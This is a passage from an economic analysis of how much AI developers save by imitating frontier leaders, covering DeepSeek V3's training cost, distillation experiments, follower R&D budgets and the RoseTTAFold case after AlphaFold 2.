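Outside checks support the total. Epoch AI multiplies 6 operations by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Taking 55 days to do that on 2,048 chips means using only about 23% of their theoretical capacity, so Epoch AI considers the reported cost high, if anything, for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, nearly the same number as DeepSeek's. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour. DeepSeek's own price is also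 an assumed rental rate. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out that the company did not actually rent its servers.

These checks take the model's size and the amount of text as given. They make the reported cost credible, but they can't show whether the model learned more from that text because a leader's model had written some of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

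In an essay published soon after R1 came out, Amodei argues that V3's low cost was roughly to be expected. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic trained it 9 to 12 months before the essay. He guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about 4× a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He also puts V3 behind Sonnet by about a factor of 2 in compute, an estimate he calls generous to DeepSeek. He concludes that a model costing 8 times less than Sonnet would be "on trend". Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3's cost was above the trend.

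The factor of 3 to 4 is too high by Amodei's own dates. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and he puts the gap between the two models at 7 to 10 months. At 4× a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that gap. With the factor of 2 for performance, V3 should have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet, so V3's cost matches the trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million.

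The factor of 2 is a judgement, and it matters more than the dates. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored lower than a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified (42.0% against 50.8%) and on GPQA-Diamond (59.1% against 65.0%). But it scored much higher on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 (90.2% against 78.3%) and AIME (39.2% against 16.0%). Someone who cares mostly about mathematics would remove the factor of 2 or even reverse it.

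The table divides the actual cost ratio by the expected one for three possible values of Sonnet's cost. A result above 1 means V3 cost less than the trend predicts, and a result below 1 means it cost more.

| Sonnet's assumed cost | Sonnet's cost ÷ V3's | Amodei's 8× | Corrected dates, V3 worse by 2× | Corrected dates, equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 1.1–1.6 |
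| $30 million | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| $50 million | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.4–2.0 | 2.8–4.0 |

So V3 may have been on the trend, as Amodei says, but a few reasonable changes to the assumptions leave a two- to fourfold saving unexplained. Part of that saving could come from DeepSeek's own engineering, which Amodei praises.

Part of the cost gap could also come from the two companies counting different things. DeepSeek credits V3's mathematics scores to distillation from an internal R1 model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 from V3 cost about $1 million, a hundred times the $10,000 listed for V3's post-training, so the $10,000 almost certainly excludes the cost of the model that supplied the reasoning data. For other kinds of question, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. The listed cost is based on chip-hours, so it excludes the annotators' wages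 too. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and concludes that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American companies.

The rate of 4× a year is also in dispute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes finds it implausible because it would compound to a gain in the thousands over the years Amodei has worked on Transformers. He credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. The engineers' work looks like a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but counting the new chips at full value already includes that gain.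 Byrnes adds that he has no experience of training language models, and Amodei has a great deal. If Byrnes is right, though, more of V3's saving needs another explanation. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a rate of 2.5× a year would leave a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 unexplained, even allowing for V3 being worse by 2×.

As a comparison for V3, Amodei also cites Sonnet's advantage over GPT-4, which came out 15 months before Sonnet and cost about ten times as much to use. That difference is in the price of running a model and may partly reflect a change in profit margins, so it is weak evidence of a trend in training costs.

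He had reasons to want this conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he argues in the essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which DeepSeek's low costs seemed to discredit. He also withholds Sonnet's exact cost, which would do the most to settle the question. But he takes no position on distillation, the explanation that would best suit a rival, and he accepts DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model.

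Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a compatible view. It guesses that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American leaders in software efficiency. If methods improve 3× a year, a leader could have matched V3 with about 60% of the compute. The lower bound on V3's imitation effect is therefore 0.6, which would mean that imitation did not help. The upper bound is 3.6 to 9 if Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, or half that if V3 was worse by 2×. These figures cover final runs only, but they rule out the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

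Even if V3's cost were exactly on the trend, imitation could still have lowered it. DeepSeek's H800 chips exchange data more slowly than H100s, so the company might have needed imitation to keep up.

### GPT-2 for $73

An old model gives a cleaner comparison because matching it no longer requires the leader's secrets. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported matching GPT-2 with nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models. OpenAI's 2019 run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which at $8 per chip-hour comes to about $43,000. Karpathy's run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

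Both figures are rental costs for a single training run, and the two models scored about the same on CORE, which combines 22 tests. OpenAI had publicly described GPT-2's design and training, so nanochat is closer to the non-imitating entrant than any developer at the frontier is. If its imitation effect is about 1, the time effect accounts for nearly the whole factor of 600.

The comparison is still somewhat biased in favor of the newer run. nanochat's rules for record attempts exclude evaluation time, and according to those rules, CORE scores can be noisy. Contributors also compete to pass GPT-2's score as fast as they can, while OpenAI in 2019 was not trying to reach that score at the lowest cost.

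Byrnes suggests that the factor of 600 might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations (making the software run faster on particular chips) and 8× from better data. He offers this as a plausibility check and says he did not examine the details. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, 30% a year for seven years. The four factors have to multiply to 600, so if optimisations were worth 5×, for example, data would be worth only 4×.

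The data factor is the largest and the hardest to classify. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages built by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They used Meta's Llama 3 70B to score several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the scores to filter a much larger collection. Training Llama 3 70B took around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and the $73 includes no share of the cost of that training.

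Filtering data this way does not count as imitation under the definition used here, because the leader in this comparison is OpenAI and the scores came from a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The method needs a model much better than the one the developer is trying to match. A developer aiming for GPT-2's level today has many such models to choose from, but a follower a few months behind the frontier may have only the leader's own, and filtering its data with those would be imitation.

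Byrnes doesn't say how much of the 8× depends on filtering text with later models and how much on other improvements in collecting and cleaning it. If all of it depends on filtering with later models, an entrant without them would pay 75 times less than OpenAI did instead of 600 times less, and costs would have fallen 1.9× a year instead of 2.5×.

Changing the data can still reduce training time after that first improvement. On nanochat's leaderboard, a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset in March 2026 cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The previous two entries, which used lower-precision arithmetic, a slightly larger model and bigger batches, had together saved only 9%. At the same rent, the run now costs about $48, nearly 900 times less than GPT-2.

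GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the yearly rate probably doesn't transfer to the frontier unchanged.

### How the assumed rate changes the answer

When nobody knows what the leader would pay today, the usual fallback is to estimate the entrant's cost from a trend. As before, *h* and *a* are the yearly gains from hardware and algorithms, and *t* is the delay in years:

imitation effect = (leader's original cost ÷ follower's cost) ÷ (*h* × *a*)ᵗ

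Suppose the follower pays 12.5 times less than the leader did 18 months earlier, and *h* is 1.3. The lowest rate in the table is nanochat's, at 2.5× per year with hardware divided out.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time effect after 18 months | Implied imitation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| 6× | 22 | 0.6 |
| 16× | 95 | 0.13 |

The entrant's cost of 13 in the running example therefore amounts to assuming that costs fall 3× a year. If they fall faster than about 4.1× a year, the implied imitation effect drops below 1. Ho and colleagues estimate 6×, but their interval runs from 1× to 50×, which implies an imitation effect anywhere between 8.4 and 0.02.

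The length of the delay matters almost as much. If costs fall 3× a year, the same cost ratio implies an imitation effect of 3.2 for a follower 12 months behind and 0.8 for one 24 months behind. Analysts who use release dates can easily misjudge the delay by six months, because companies may hold back finished models for different lengths of time.

An imitation effect of 0.6 would mean that the follower paid 1.7 times what it would have paid without copying, and 0.13 would mean that it paid almost eight times as much. Copying is unlikely to have raised costs, so a value below 1 probably means that the comparison is flawed. Costs may have fallen more slowly than assumed, or the follower may have had worse chips or less skilled engineers than the developers who set the trend. The follower may also have built a better model than the leader's, or counted more of its costs.

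A value below 1 doesn't rule out copying either. Suppose that, with its engineers and chips, the follower would have paid three times the trend cost without copying, and copying halved that to 1.5 times. The formula then gives 0.67, although the true imitation effect is 2.

The 16× rate is especially unsuitable as a baseline because many of the models used to estimate it came from followers with access to a leader's outputs. If every follower saved money by copying, the trend would already include that saving. The formula would then give a typical follower an imitation effect of about 1, whether copying had cut costs by a factor of 4 or 40.

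That trend also includes only the models trained with the least compute, so using it means comparing the follower with the most efficient developer at each date. But the entrant is supposed to be only as competent as the follower. An ordinary company would therefore score below 1 on this test even if nobody in the industry had copied anything.

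## Experiments that train models with and without a stronger teacher

Researchers can test the effect of distillation by training two copies of a model and giving only one of them a stronger model's answers. This comparison is useful because real companies differ in too many ways for their costs alone to show how much copying saves. Other channels of imitation can't be tested this way, because researchers can't remove, for example, what a developer has heard from a rival's engineers.

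In the ideal design, both copies start from the same base model, one that has only been pre-trained. They get the same questions and the same compute, and only the source of the answers differs. The compute should include what is used to query the teacher but not what was used to train it, since a follower doesn't pay for that training. The researchers would then raise the untaught copy's compute budget until its score matched the taught copy's, and the ratio of the two budgets would be the saving. None of the experiments below does all of this. Most report scores, which someone then has to convert into costs.

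### Changing only the source of the answers

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, came close to this design on a small scale. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, answer each of 7,500 mathematics questions 256 times, then trained it on up to eight of its correct solutions per question. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct solutions from a version that had gone through reinforcement learning.

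| Further training | Accuracy on 500 new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6% |
| On its own correct solutions | 63.4% |
| On solutions from the reinforcement-learned version | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement learning itself | 74.8% |

Both sets of solutions were correct, but the teacher's raised accuracy by 11 points more. They gave the student nearly everything that reinforcement learning had achieved, so a developer who had them could have skipped that stage. (An appendix lists the untrained model at 60.6%, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

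This teacher was no larger than its student and had the same pre-training, so its developer could have produced it without outside help. To measure what a stronger teacher adds, Kim and colleagues counted how many questions each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. On the 2025 AIME competition, the original model solved 56.7% of the questions, and no more with 512 attempts. A version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs solved 70.0%.

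Kim and colleagues also trained their own version of the student on solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model, using only questions the student could already solve occasionally. This version got more questions right on the first attempt (68% against 60% on the 500 questions), but with many attempts it did no better than the student without this training. The researchers conclude that a teacher extends what a student can solve only by giving it new knowledge, and that better reasoning habits just make it more reliable.

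The conclusion is plausible, but the two taught models differed in more than knowledge. DeepSeek's learned from up to 800,000 responses, while the other learned from at most 30,000 written by a different teacher. If the conclusion is right, a follower with no teacher could still acquire the reasoning habits through its own reinforcement learning, but it would need more or better pre-training to acquire the knowledge.

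### R1's outputs against a model's own trial and error

DeepSeek ran a larger comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. It trained another copy on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It also trained smaller Qwen models on the same samples.

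| Benchmark | 32B, own reinforcement learning | 32B, taught by R1 | 14B, taught by R1 | 7B, taught by R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 53.1% | 37.6% |

DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32B model, one with a stronger teacher and one without. The copy with a teacher scored higher on every benchmark, by 26 points on AIME and 3 on MATH-500. The other copy was a reasonable baseline, since it roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. But DeepSeek didn't train the two copies with equal compute, so the scores alone don't show how much compute the teacher saved.

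The copy trained without a teacher may still have learned from other models' reasoning through its pre-training text, since Alibaba released the base model around the time OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7B mathematics model from August 2024, before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary instruction-trained version, so reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

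Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the computing time for two training methods that started from the same 8B model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024. Distillation from a stronger teacher took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model gets one score for a whole attempt, whereas a teacher can correct it at every token.

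Making this stage ten times cheaper reduces the cost of the whole model by much less. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek spent about $5.6 million on V3's final run and about $1 million more turning it into R1. If distillation had made the second step ten times cheaper, the total would have fallen from $6.6 million to $5.7 million, a factor of less than 1.2. The factor would be larger for a developer that spends a larger share of its budget on reinforcement learning. Both of Alibaba's figures exclude the cost of training the teacher, which a follower avoids but an entrant may not.

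### Right answers without the working

A student model can also improve from the training questions themselves. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the teacher's using Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. They tested it without further training, then trained it on questions with only their final answers, and then on reasoning traces (written-out working) from three commercial models. The problems came from GSM8K, which is at primary-school level, and MATH, which is at competition level.

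| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On MATH, training on questions and answers alone raised the student's score by about 10 points, which is 92% of the gain with Gemini's traces and 67% of the gain with Claude's. The teachers' traces added between 1 and 5 points. Comparing the taught students only with the untrained one would wrongly attribute the full gain of 11 to 15 points to the teachers.

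GSM8K looks like the opposite case, because questions and answers account for only about 5% of the gain. But the untrained Llama model's score of 0.76% is suspiciously low for its size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists GSM8K scores of 44% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, both before any post-training. The models are different and the test procedure probably is too, but such a large gap suggests the Llama model often failed to produce an answer in the form the test required.

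Training on bare answers teaches a model the form of an answer, but it also teaches the model to skip the working, which hurts on problems with several steps. Some of the 50-point gain may therefore come from seeing written-out steps, whoever wrote them. Allouah and colleagues didn't train any group on solutions written by people or by the student itself, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain required a stronger model.

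### From test scores to compute

To turn a score into a saving, one asks how much pre-training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the teacher. If every tenfold increase in compute adds *m* points to a score, and the teacher adds *g* points, then

compute saving = 10^(*g* ÷ *m*)

Suppose the teacher adds 10 points on each of two benchmarks. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points on the first and only 5 on the second, the teacher cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 on the first and 100 on the second. The calculated reduction in compute will therefore be very large on any benchmark where extra compute barely helps, even if the student has learned to answer only that one kind of question.

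This may be why the published conversions differ so much. Epoch AI uses the effect of distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models to estimate a saving, and gets a severalfold saving on GPQA-Diamond but multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It finds this gap suspicious and gives more weight to evidence from broad sets of benchmarks.

DeepSeek's own table allows a more conservative conversion, because the untaught model in it had at least learned to reason. The taught 7B model beat the untaught 32B one on AIME and MATH-500, with less than a quarter of the parameters. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the smallest taught model to beat it was the 14B one. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If the models trained on equal amounts of text, distillation would therefore reduce the pre-training compute needed by a factor of at least 4 on the two mathematics benchmarks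 and between 2 and 5 on the other two. The mathematics figures somewhat overstate the benefit of distillation, because the 7B model came from a line Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

Epoch AI uses two pieces of evidence for broad capability and describes both as weak. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on 6 times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats 6× as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. But 6× is an upper limit only if the models Olmo 3 beat were not distilled themselves. If they were, as Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models were, the comparison leaves out what they gained from distillation.

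Training on fewer tokens also doesn't necessarily reduce the total cost proportionally. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that the team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data (training text written by models). DeepSeek's entire final training run for V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, though on different chips.

Epoch AI also cites as evidence the "mini" models that OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they may have several times fewer parameters, yet they do only slightly worse on various benchmarks. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reading is optimistic, because the small models do much worse on some other tests.

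It concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold for broad capability and by far more for a narrow skill, but that this is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It adds that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, in which case even the several-fold figure would be too high for ordinary use.

DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training of R1's student on the 800,000 written samples, about 4 billion tokens in all, although a note in Epoch AI's article says that the student saw the teacher's probabilities. Training on written samples makes the R1 results more relevant to real followers, because a follower could do the same with any teacher whose text it has.

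### The next-best teacher

All these savings compare having a teacher with having none, but a developer without access to the leader's model still has other teachers. It can train a larger model of its own and distil that, or it can use an open-weight model from another company. The right control for measuring imitation is therefore a student with the best teacher it could use otherwise:

imitation effect from distillation = cost with the next-best teacher ÷ cost with the leader's model as teacher

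In the invented example, the entrant pays 13 and the follower pays 8, so the imitation effect is 13 ÷ 8, or about 1.6. The entrant's 13 is what it pays when it uses the best teacher available to it. If it would pay 40 with no teacher, an experiment that compares training on the leader's outputs with training without a teacher would give 40 ÷ 8 = 5, about three times too high.

*The Distillation Game* includes a usable version of this control, although Allouah and colleagues ran it for another purpose. In their main experiments, they trained the same Llama student on traces from an open-weight teacher, the 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, compared with 52% to 55% and 12% to 16% when the teachers were commercial models. In this setting, losing access to the commercial models would have done almost no harm to the student's scores.

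One reason may be that an open-weight teacher's full reasoning is available, while commercial providers often show only a summary. A 3B student may also be too small to benefit from a better teacher. A teacher doesn't have to be much stronger than its student to help. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 1.7B Qwen model improved from about 12% to 30% in mathematics after 250 training steps with an open-weight 4B Qwen model as its teacher.

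That experiment and Alibaba's 1,800-hour run both used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. Commercial APIs withhold those probabilities, so a follower can use this cheap method with its own models or open-weight ones as teachers, but not with the leader's. A weaker teacher whose probabilities are available may therefore be more useful to a follower than a stronger one it can only query.

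The next-best teacher isn't always this good. These experiments are mostly about mathematics, where, according to Interconnects, there are now plenty of models to distil from. But in February 2026, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with tools), though he expected the lead to shrink within months. If only the leader's model has a skill, an entrant that can't imitate it has to develop the skill from scratch or wait, so the imitation effect could be close to the full saving from having a teacher. Nobody has published the equivalent of the Llama experiment for agentic work.

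An entrant's own teacher model can be expensive too. Alibaba distils its small models from flagships that it trains anyway, so the teacher adds little to their cost. But a follower that is training its flagship has no larger model of its own to distil from. It can train a specialist as the teacher, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to teach V3 mathematics, but then the flagship's cost should include the cost of the specialist.

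The open-weight teacher may itself have learned from the leader. The Llama student's teacher had learned from R1, whose base model had trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. An entrant that strictly avoided the leader's outputs would also have to avoid such teachers. Its next-best teacher would then be weaker, which would make the imitation effect larger by an amount these experiments can't measure.

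### What small students can't show about large followers

Reinforcement learning works better on large models, so experiments on small ones exaggerate the advantage of having a teacher. In its early work on R1, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. When it applied the method to V3's 671B base model, the score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked examples from a teacher. That is higher than the 72.6% the 32B student reached with R1's help. A follower large enough to compete with the leader is much more like V3 than like any of the students.

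Small students are also bad at storing facts. The 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much more than its knowledge or abilities. Since then, base models have improved, and reasoning models provide long worked solutions whose final answers a follower can check. As a result, the 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs beats GPT-4o on AIME math problems, 28.9% to 9.3%, though it trails on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%.

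Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and it notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge. A larger student can store more facts, but it still has to learn them from training data, and R1's samples total only 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text in V3's pre-training. A follower that wants a broadly knowledgeable model therefore still has to pay for pre-training or build on an open-weight model that someone else paid to pre-train.

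Large-scale reinforcement learning is another cost that a teacher can't remove. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and according to Interconnects, generating them makes up most of the compute cost. If costs that a teacher can't remove make up 40% of what an entrant would spend, even a perfect, free teacher could cut the total by at most a factor of 2.5. A teacher's solutions may still shorten the process by giving the student a better start. DeepSeek says that adding reinforcement learning could substantially improve its distilled models, but it didn't try this, so its results don't show how much reinforcement learning a distilled model would still need.

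The published figures also come mostly from attempts that worked. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and describes choosing the training data as a research problem. Among the three commercial teachers of the Llama student, GPT-5.4 mini's traces gave the best result on GSM8K, while Claude's gave the best result on MATH. A follower has to run its own experiments to find out which outputs help its model.

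## What followers still spend on finding out what works

Training on a leader's answers makes a follower's training cheaper, but knowing what the leader learned from its experiments could save far more. A follower that already knew which ideas work could skip much of the trial work, a type of expense that DeepSeek excluded from its headline cost for V3. Its total development would then cost much less, even if its final run cost as much as the leader's.

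Denain and Wu (2026) derive a test from this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If followers skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research spending than of the leader's. The test is useful here because cheaper chips reduce the cost of both experiments and final runs, leaving that share roughly unchanged.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went on final training runs. With those proportions, a follower that needed no experiments would spend about a tenth of the leader's total, even if its final runs were no cheaper. Halving the cost of the final runs while spending the same on experiments would save only 5%.

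### Three companies' budgets

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations used to train each model, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed a developer achieves in practice, and the hourly rent for the chips. They compared each year's spending with the models released in a 12-month period that started one quarter later, because companies pay for research some months before a release.

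| Company | R&D compute in 2024 | Period used for the share | Final runs' share | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 – June 2025 | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 – September 2025 | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Both followers still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Epoch AI concludes that learning from the leaders doesn't remove the cost of experiments.

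Relative to their final runs, MiniMax and Z.ai did spend less on other work than OpenAI. The final run's share of total spending was 2.4 times OpenAI's at MiniMax and 1.3 times at Z.ai. If imitation explained the whole difference, skipping experiments would have cut MiniMax's total bill by a factor of 2.4 and Z.ai's by a factor of 1.3. MiniMax also looks like a plausible imitator, since Anthropic accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than either of the other two companies Anthropic named.

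But MiniMax's high share depends on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of its final runs. That estimate is very rough, at $18 million with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. Text from Claude could hardly have helped much to train a video model, so the figure without Hailuo is better for judging whether distillation saved MiniMax any experiments.

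Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't remove its experiments. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also took a third of the research compute, final runs would make up about 18% of the rest. The 90% interval for the 12.2% estimate is 6.4% to 23.5%, so in proportion to its final runs, MiniMax may have experimented more than OpenAI or less than half as much.

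### What else could explain the shares

OpenAI's share is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research. The share would be 12%, the same as Z.ai's, if the cost were spread over one year, and 8% if it were spread over three. The figures come from documents that OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year.

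Most of the $500 million also went on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, at $2 per chip-hour, gives about $370 million. OpenAI then trained the next model in the series with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A leader's share can therefore change a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to followers. The 2024 figures are also old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

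The followers' accounts don't separate experiments from final runs either. MiniMax reports a single figure for training-related cloud services, which covers training, architectural experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. That figure is about $180 million for the 12 months in the table, of which the final runs account for about $41 million. Adding salaries and other research expenses brings the total to $231 million and lowers the final runs' share to 18%. Z.ai's figure covers the computing services it bought but not the hardware it owned, so the true share for its final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

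These are also shares of money, not of computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. Final runs would therefore take a larger share at all three companies if measured in FLOP. The conversion into dollars is also imprecise, because the cost of a run varies by a factor of almost five across the assumed ranges for chip rent and utilization.

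A small budget can also raise the final run's share of spending without any imitation. A competitive model needs a final run of a minimum size, and a company that can barely afford one has little left for experiments. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI.

Other factors could instead hide a real saving. A follower that no longer has to rediscover the leader's methods may spend the money on testing its own ideas, hoping to overtake. Its spending on experiments would then not fall, even though it had learned a great deal from the leader. Collecting, filtering and testing a leader's answers also costs money outside the final run, so the final run could account for a smaller share of spending at a company that distils heavily than at one that doesn't.

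The test can miss savings from imitation if imitation also makes the final run cheaper. Suppose the leader spends 90 on experiments and 10 on its final run. A follower that skips half the experiments spends 45 and 10, so the final run's share of its spending is 18%, compared with the leader's 10%. A second follower that also halves the cost of its final run through distillation spends 45 and 5, which puts the share back at 10%. The second follower saved more by imitating, but the test would show no savings.

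OpenAI is also a poor substitute for the entrant that doesn't imitate the leader. That entrant could still skip every experiment whose result had been published, so its share would probably also be higher than the leader's. Comparing followers with OpenAI therefore wrongly attributes savings from public papers to the leader's secrets. The evidence covers only three companies, with wide margins of error for each. Denain and Wu call it inconclusive, which seems right.

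### AlphaFold 2 and the value of an outline

A follower's budget doesn't show whether it knew how to reach a goal or only that the goal was reachable. Knowing only that it is reachable is less useful, but can still save a lot. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, each costing 1 unit to try at full scale, and only one works. A developer who knows the method spends 1 unit. A developer who knows only that someone has succeeded spends 5.5 units on average. One who knows neither may give up after three failures, or never start.

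In the best-documented case, the follower knew that the leader's method worked but only partly how. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At the end of 2020 it won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its design there but didn't publish the method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a group led from the University of Washington published a rival system called RoseTTAFold.

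Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they had learned from the conference:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, the mechanism behind Transformers, to connect distant parts of a protein.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
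- A further network refined the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all of this together, from the sequence to the final structure.

Although this narrowed the search, Baek and colleagues still had to try many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Their first successful version had two tracks, like AlphaFold 2, and did considerably better than the group's earlier system. They then added a third track of their own, so that the network could work on the three-dimensional structure at the same time as the sequence and the distances, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked on the structure afterwards. The three-track version gave the best results of any they tested.

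RoseTTAFold did not fully catch up. Epoch AI read the average scores off the published charts as 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2. That doesn't mean the outline halved the cost, because the cheaper system was also worse and nobody knows how much compute would have closed the gap. (DeepMind also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold made one quick pass.)

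Before it heard the outline, the group had ranked second at CASP14 with its earlier system, but a long way behind AlphaFold 2. It closed most of that gap within about five months, and RoseTTAFold was running in a public test by 15 May 2021. In that test it beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. Those servers' developers also had access to the conference outline, although some may not have tried to use it. This suggests that the outline was most useful to a group that already had the skills and a working system.

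None of this counts as imitation here, because DeepMind had presented the outline publicly. RoseTTAFold is therefore a rare case that comes close to the non-imitating entrant, and its progress belongs to the time effect. A company can reveal a lot by announcing a result and sketching the design, even if it keeps the code and training details private.

### Reasoning models after o1

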